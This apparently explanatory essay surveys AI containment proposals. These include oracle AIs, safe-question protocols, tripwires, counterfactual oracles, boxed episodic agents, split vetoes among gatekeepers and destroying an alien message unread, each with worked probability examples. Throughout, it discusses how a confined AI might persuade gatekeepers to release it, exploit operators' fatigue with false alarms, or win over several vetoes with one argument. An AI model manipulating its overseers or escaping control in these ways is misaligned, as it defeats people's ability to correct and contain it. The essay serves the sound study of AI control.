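An oracle can't act on its own answers, so their effects depend on the people who read them. A gatekeeper who promises never to release an oracle must therefore also resolve not to act on answers he doesn't understand. Accepting a dangerous blueprint could do a laboratory serious harm, but it didn't count as a loss under the rules of Yudkowsky's AI-box game, so gatekeepers there didn't need this second commitment.

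The resolution not to act on such answers may be harder to keep than the resolution not to release the oracle. People build an oracle to use its answers, but they can go for years without wanting to release it. It is also harder to tell when someone has broken the resolution not to act. An engineer who has checked nine-tenths of a design and is short of time may feel that he understands it well enough.

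### Questions with short answers

Roman Yampolskiy's *Leakproofing the singularity* (2012) proposed a stricter protocol, meant to delay the harm a superintelligence might do while letting people benefit from it. He thought open-ended questions gave an AI too much opportunity to influence people, so he would allow only "safe questions" with restricted answers. He called a question safe if people could eventually find the answer without the AI. Only unintelligent programs would supervise the AI and communicate with it, and they would have no option to release it.

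Suppose a laboratory has two candidate drugs and knows that exactly one of them works. It can test only one at a time, each test takes five years, and it can't sell a drug that hasn't passed. If it picks the order at random, it will have a drug to sell after seven and a half years on average. An AI that correctly names the drug to test first saves an average of two and a half years. If the AI names the wrong one, the laboratory loses time but still learns from its own tests which drug works.

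The answer is also too short to contain an argument. Even a hundred yes-or-no answers carry only about as much information as a dozen typed characters. The questioner therefore doesn't need to be good at resisting persuasion, but he must never ask the AI to explain itself. His colleagues will want to know why it chose that drug, and he has to refuse them even though the explanation might be more useful to them than the answer.

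In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy called long-term, secure confinement unlikely. He hoped only that his protocol would give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution.

### A few people, carefully chosen

In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) wrote that restricting an AI to multiple-choice answers would stop it from talking its way out, but would make it far less useful and much harder to study. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking.) They called a measure heavy if it had drawbacks of this kind, and light if it burdened developers no more than using ordinary software. They asked whether lighter measures could still reduce the risk during testing.

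They cited Yudkowsky's games, and other players' repetitions of them, as a reason not to rely on gatekeepers. They wrote that nobody should hold a two-way conversation with an untrusted AI above some level of intelligence, and that people should be very careful even with the log files of a still more intelligent one.

Developers who follow this advice have to judge when the AI has become too clever and then stop talking to it. They would normally judge this by testing the AI, but Babcock and colleagues point out that the tests that would show whether testing is safe may be unsafe themselves. They therefore have to give up a useful conversation before they have proof that it is dangerous.

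Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, were somewhat more hopeful about operators. Most research on human error in computer security covers large numbers of ordinary employees, but only a very small number of people need to deal directly with an AGI, so a laboratory can screen and train them carefully. However, these people might face extremely clever trickery, and informal evidence from AI-box games suggested that containing an AI would be difficult. An employee might also release it on purpose for ideological reasons.

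Nobody had screened or trained the gatekeepers in the games, so the games don't refute the case for screening. Suppose one candidate in five is weak and gives in 30% of the time, while the others give in 1% of the time. A gatekeeper picked at random gives in 6.8% of the time. If the laboratory hires only candidates who hold out in five trial games, about 4% of its hires will be weak, and the average chance of giving in falls to 2.2%.

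Screening has then removed two-thirds of the risk, but the laboratory can't assume its trials were as hard as the real job. If the AI is more persuasive than the people who played it, candidates who seemed firm may give in. Training has the same limitation. Babcock and colleagues noted that countermeasures to persuasion were still unexplored.

Operators also need resolve to obey alarms. The 2017 guidelines recommend tripwires, monitoring systems that shut the AI down if it seems to be malfunctioning or unsafe. Developers might ignore or disable the tripwires after too many apparent false alarms, with disastrous results.

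Operators can easily learn to ignore alarms, even from a fairly good tripwire. Suppose it goes off in 90% of dangerous sessions and 1% of harmless ones, and one session in 10,000 is dangerous. Operators will then see about 111 false alarms for every real one. They have to take the 112th alarm as seriously as the first, even though nearly all the earlier ones were false.

The guidelines' more moderate measures include outside supervision, tested with varied drills, and preventing the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. An operator who has shut the system down in many drills will probably hesitate less when he has to do it for real. The guidelines also suggest that the alarm system might need to censor the details of what happened. Whoever decides whether to restart the AI would then do so without reading everything it had produced.

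Containment designs also require resolve from the laboratory. Babcock and colleagues expected heavy containment to be infeasible in a competitive race, because anyone who used it would fall behind. They also worried that a researcher might break something essential to security to get around an inconvenient restriction. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause when its competitors pressed ahead, so a laboratory might well drop a burdensome containment rule for the same reason.

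### Answers that nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke tried to remove the oracle's reason to influence people. They call their design a counterfactual oracle because it does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

Suppose a health service asks such an oracle how many people will go to hospital with influenza next month. One time in 100, chosen at random, software keeps anyone from ever seeing the oracle's forecast and scores it against the true figure at the end of the month. The other 99 times, people read the forecast and use it, but the oracle gets no score.

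The oracle can earn a score only when nobody reads its forecast, so it gains nothing by writing one that influences a reader. Even if an oracle isn't trying to influence anyone, its published forecast of a severe outbreak might turn out wrong because it persuades more people to get vaccinated. The counterfactual oracle ignores this effect because it aims to be right in the case where nobody reads its forecast.

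A gatekeeper who gives way easily does little harm here, because the oracle has no reason to take advantage of him. But the design works only if people leave the erased answers unread. For example, an honest forecast might score 0.8 whether or not anyone reads it, while a forecast written to influence its reader scores 0.5 if unread and the maximum of 1 if read. The oracle then gains from trying to influence people only if it expects them to read more than 60% of the answers they were supposed to erase.

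That leaves a lot of room for human weakness, but only because the score can't go above 1. If a forecast that influenced its reader could score 10, the oracle would gain from writing one once it expected people to read more than about 3% of the erased answers. A laboratory that doesn't trust its staff should therefore cap the score and use software that makes erased answers unrecoverable.

The staff will be most tempted to read a withheld forecast when they need it badly. They can use the oracle's forecasts 99 times out of 100, but the one withheld might be about an epidemic. They must also resist asking the same question again, because if they act on the second answer, the first will be scored against events that the oracle's advice may have changed.

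The commitment resembles a promise to destroy, but people give up only one answer at a time, on randomly chosen occasions, instead of the whole AI. However, they can ask only questions whose answers will become known without the oracle's help. They also have to be patient, because if one answer in 100 is erased, a thousand questions produce only ten scores for the oracle to learn from.

### An agent with nothing to gain outside

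Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter designed an agent that can work on a wider range of tasks. A human operator sits in a sealed room with the computer, sets the agent a task and scores what it does at each step. The agent tries to maximize its total score for the current episode, which lasts a fixed number of steps, and gives no weight to anything after it. If the operator leaves the room early, the episode ends and the remaining steps score zero.

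In a 20-step episode with a maximum score of 1 per step, for example, an agent whose operator leaves after the 15th step can score at most 15. Anything the agent says can affect the outside world only after the door has opened, when its score is already final. The agent therefore gains nothing from being released, and if it understands this, it would prefer the operator to stay.

In the earlier examples, release was worth ten times as much to the AI as staying in the box, so the gatekeeper needed either great firmness or a credible threat. If release is worth nothing to the AI, the gatekeeper needs neither.

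The operator still has to score the work honestly. The agent's goal is to get high scores from him, so it has a reason to influence him while they are in the room together. But the consequences of failure are much milder than in the AI-box game. If he gives full marks for bad work, the laboratory ends up with an agent that is useless but still contained.

The laboratory needs more resolve than the operator does. Nobody can stay in a sealed room for the length of a serious research project, so there will be pressure to let the operator come and go without ending the episode. The agent would then have an incentive to influence what happens outside. When an episode ends, the operator brings out whatever the agent has produced, and other people have to decide whether they understand it well enough to use it, as they would with an oracle.

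Cohen and his colleagues proved their safety result in the limit, after the agent has had as long as it needs to learn how its scores arise. The proof also depends on assumptions about which explanations of its experience the agent will settle on. Early in training, the agent might wrongly believe that events outside the room affect its score. The design therefore relies least on human resolve once the agent has learned a great deal, and its makers may have to be more careful before then.

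### Three people with separate vetoes

A laboratory that wants to keep the option of releasing the AI can divide the power to release it among several people. Suppose it appoints three gatekeepers, each with a veto, and each would give in 10% of the time. If their decisions are independent, all three would give in only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

The gatekeepers' decisions won't be independent if the AI has an argument that works on everyone. The table below shows how much this matters when each gatekeeper's individual chance of giving in stays at 10%.

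| Chance that the AI has an argument that works on everyone | Chance that all three give in |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% |

A 1% chance of an argument that persuades every gatekeeper makes the whole group about 11 times as likely to give in. Adding gatekeepers hardly helps, because it reduces only the risk from each person's own weaknesses. Even ten gatekeepers would all give in 1.0% of the time.

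Vermeer and Heitzenrater take the optimistic side of the dispute about groups in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, which summarises their report for RAND, an American research organisation. They treat people as a possible way round a security system, but they hypothesise that persuasion "is not assured" and that an AI relying on it would face uncertainty and be likely to be detected. To make persuasion even harder, they recommend requiring several people to authorise an action or dividing a secret among them.

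If the three gatekeepers decide independently, an AI that approaches all of them meets at least one refusal 99.9% of the time. If whoever refuses reports the attempt, the laboratory can shut the AI down before it tries again, and that risk may deter the AI from trying at all. But this assumes that the person who refused noticed the AI was trying to persuade him, and he may remember only an interesting conversation.

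*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the RAND report, is more doubtful. It quotes the report's argument that requiring several people to act together means "compounding the likelihood of failure", and its claim that the AI's chance of success can be made "vanishingly small". The commentary describes this part of the report as stronger than the rest, but expresses uncertainty about whether the claim is true.

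If the AI persuades by adapting what it says to each listener, it has to start again with each gatekeeper. A gatekeeper it has won over doesn't acquire its skill, so he may be no better at persuading the others than before. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI changed the minds of about half the people who initially opposed a policy, so even a very persuasive AI fails with many people.

If the content of the argument is what persuades gatekeepers, the optimistic case is weaker. Anyone can repeat a striking claim, and colleagues may examine it less critically when they hear it from a friend than from the AI. People who share an employer and a training course also tend to have the same blind spots. An argument might persuade all three gatekeepers because it is correct, but the laboratory can't determine from their agreement alone whether it is.

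People also disagree about whether gatekeepers should talk to each other. If they talk, one may point out a mistake that the other two missed. But in the experiment by Deutsch and Gerard, students went along with a group that was plainly wrong, and a gatekeeper outvoted by two colleagues he respects may do the same. The laboratory could have each gatekeeper sign his decision before any discussion, as some of those students did, and afterwards allow changes only from release to refusal.

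Each gatekeeper may also be less careful because he knows that two others will check. If this raises each one's chance of giving in from 10% to 30%, all three give in 2.7% of the time, even when their decisions are independent. That is still lower than the 10% chance with one careful gatekeeper, but 27 times the 0.1% originally calculated for three.

If a decision must be unanimous, one person's illness can hold it up. A laboratory might therefore use a shared secret that any three of five people can reconstruct. If each person independently gives in 10% of the time, at least three give in about 0.86% of the time. To cope with absences, the laboratory has accepted more than eight times the 0.1% risk it would face if three people all had to agree. Like the other figures, this one leaves out the chance that the AI has an argument that would persuade everyone.

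The RAND report looks beyond containing a single AI and considers how to protect American infrastructure from a hostile superintelligence, wherever it comes from. The commentary regards this as a major advantage, because such defences would also help against an AI that somebody else had failed to contain. But it asks whether people can realistically put layers of human guards around everything that needs protecting.

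A gatekeeper failure rate that looks excellent for one laboratory might be inadequate for a country with thousands of guarded places. If 10,000 places each had three independent gatekeepers with a joint failure rate of 0.1%, an AI that tried all of them would get past the gatekeepers at about ten. But it would also be refused many times along the way, so the defence would depend on how quickly people reported those refusals and how quickly everyone else reacted.

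### A message from space

People might also have to decide what to do with a dangerous AI outside a laboratory. Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible*, consider an extraterrestrial message that is too complex to read without a computer and might contain an AI. They argue that nobody could be certain of making such a message safe, so people who wanted to avoid all risk would have to destroy it.

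Destroying a message unread should be easier than keeping the promise in the 2013 variant, where the gatekeeper sees at least one sentence. The recipients would only have to look long enough to learn that the message was complex. However, astronomers have made something like the opposite promise. A declaration by the International Academy of Astronautics calls for recordings of such messages to go to international institutions and the scientific community, and Hippke and Learned report that most scientists searching for extraterrestrial intelligence agree. If the message repeated and amateurs picked it up, nobody could destroy it.

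Hippke and Learned then imagine a small government group that keeps the message secret and runs it on an isolated computer on the Moon, with remote-controlled fusion bombs to end the experiment at any moment. They think people would still defeat this arrangement. The guards have feelings and go home after work, and somebody may leak the secret. A movement to release the AI could form and perhaps become a majority, and Hippke and Learned doubt that a democratic government should, or even could, resist it. They expect a dictatorship would eventually fall.

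A gatekeeper who is willing to press the button might still find that his government has forbidden it. Screening and training gatekeepers can't prevent that, and giving the key to someone else only changes whom the public has to pressure. A government's promise holds only while people support it or can't change it.

Hippke and Learned conclude that an AI with any chance of escape in a given period will eventually be free. That is true if the chance stays the same, but not if it falls quickly enough. At a constant 1% a year, the AI has about a 39% chance of escaping within 50 years, and that figure approaches 100% over time. If the risk is 10% in the first year and halves each year after, the chance that the AI ever escapes is only about 19%.

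The risk might fall like this if people learned from each year's experience, but it could rise if they grew bored or became attached to the AI. They could also limit the total risk by ending the experiment on a fixed date. That would be another promise to destroy the AI, and they would have to keep it just when the AI had become most useful.

Hippke and Learned don't recommend destroying the message. They "strongly encourage" people to read it because they believe the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large. They give no probabilities, but the earlier figures for releasing an AI show how this could be reasonable. If a friendly message is worth 100 and a hostile one is worth −10,000, reading is worthwhile on average when the chance of hostility is below about 1%. So people can agree that no safeguard is certain and still decline to make the promise that would avoid the risk.

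### The designs compared

| Design | What people still have to do | What supports it | What undercuts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle AI | Refuse release, and refuse to act on answers they don't understand | The AI can only answer questions | People build it in order to act on its answers |
| Yampolskiy's safe questions | Never ask for an explanation | Short answers can't contain arguments | Explanations are useful, and rivals may ask for them |
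| Screened and trained operators | Resist persuasion and obey every alarm | Babcock and colleagues note that only a few people need to deal with the AI | Gatekeepers gave in in six of the 11 best-known games, and false alarms teach operators to ignore real ones |
| Counterfactual oracle | Leave erased answers unread and not repeat the question | The oracle gains nothing by influencing readers | People may need the erased answer badly |
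| Boxed episodic agent | Score honestly, and end the episode whenever the operator leaves | The agent gains nothing from release once it understands its scores | The proof applies in the limit and depends on assumptions |
| Separate vetoes | Decide independently and report attempts at persuasion | Three independent people with a 10% chance each all give in 0.1% of the time | One argument that works on everyone can bring this back to 10% |
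| Destroying a message unread | Give up a possibly enormous benefit, whatever the public wants | Nobody hears an argument | Astronomers favour sharing messages, and Hippke and Learned favour reading them |
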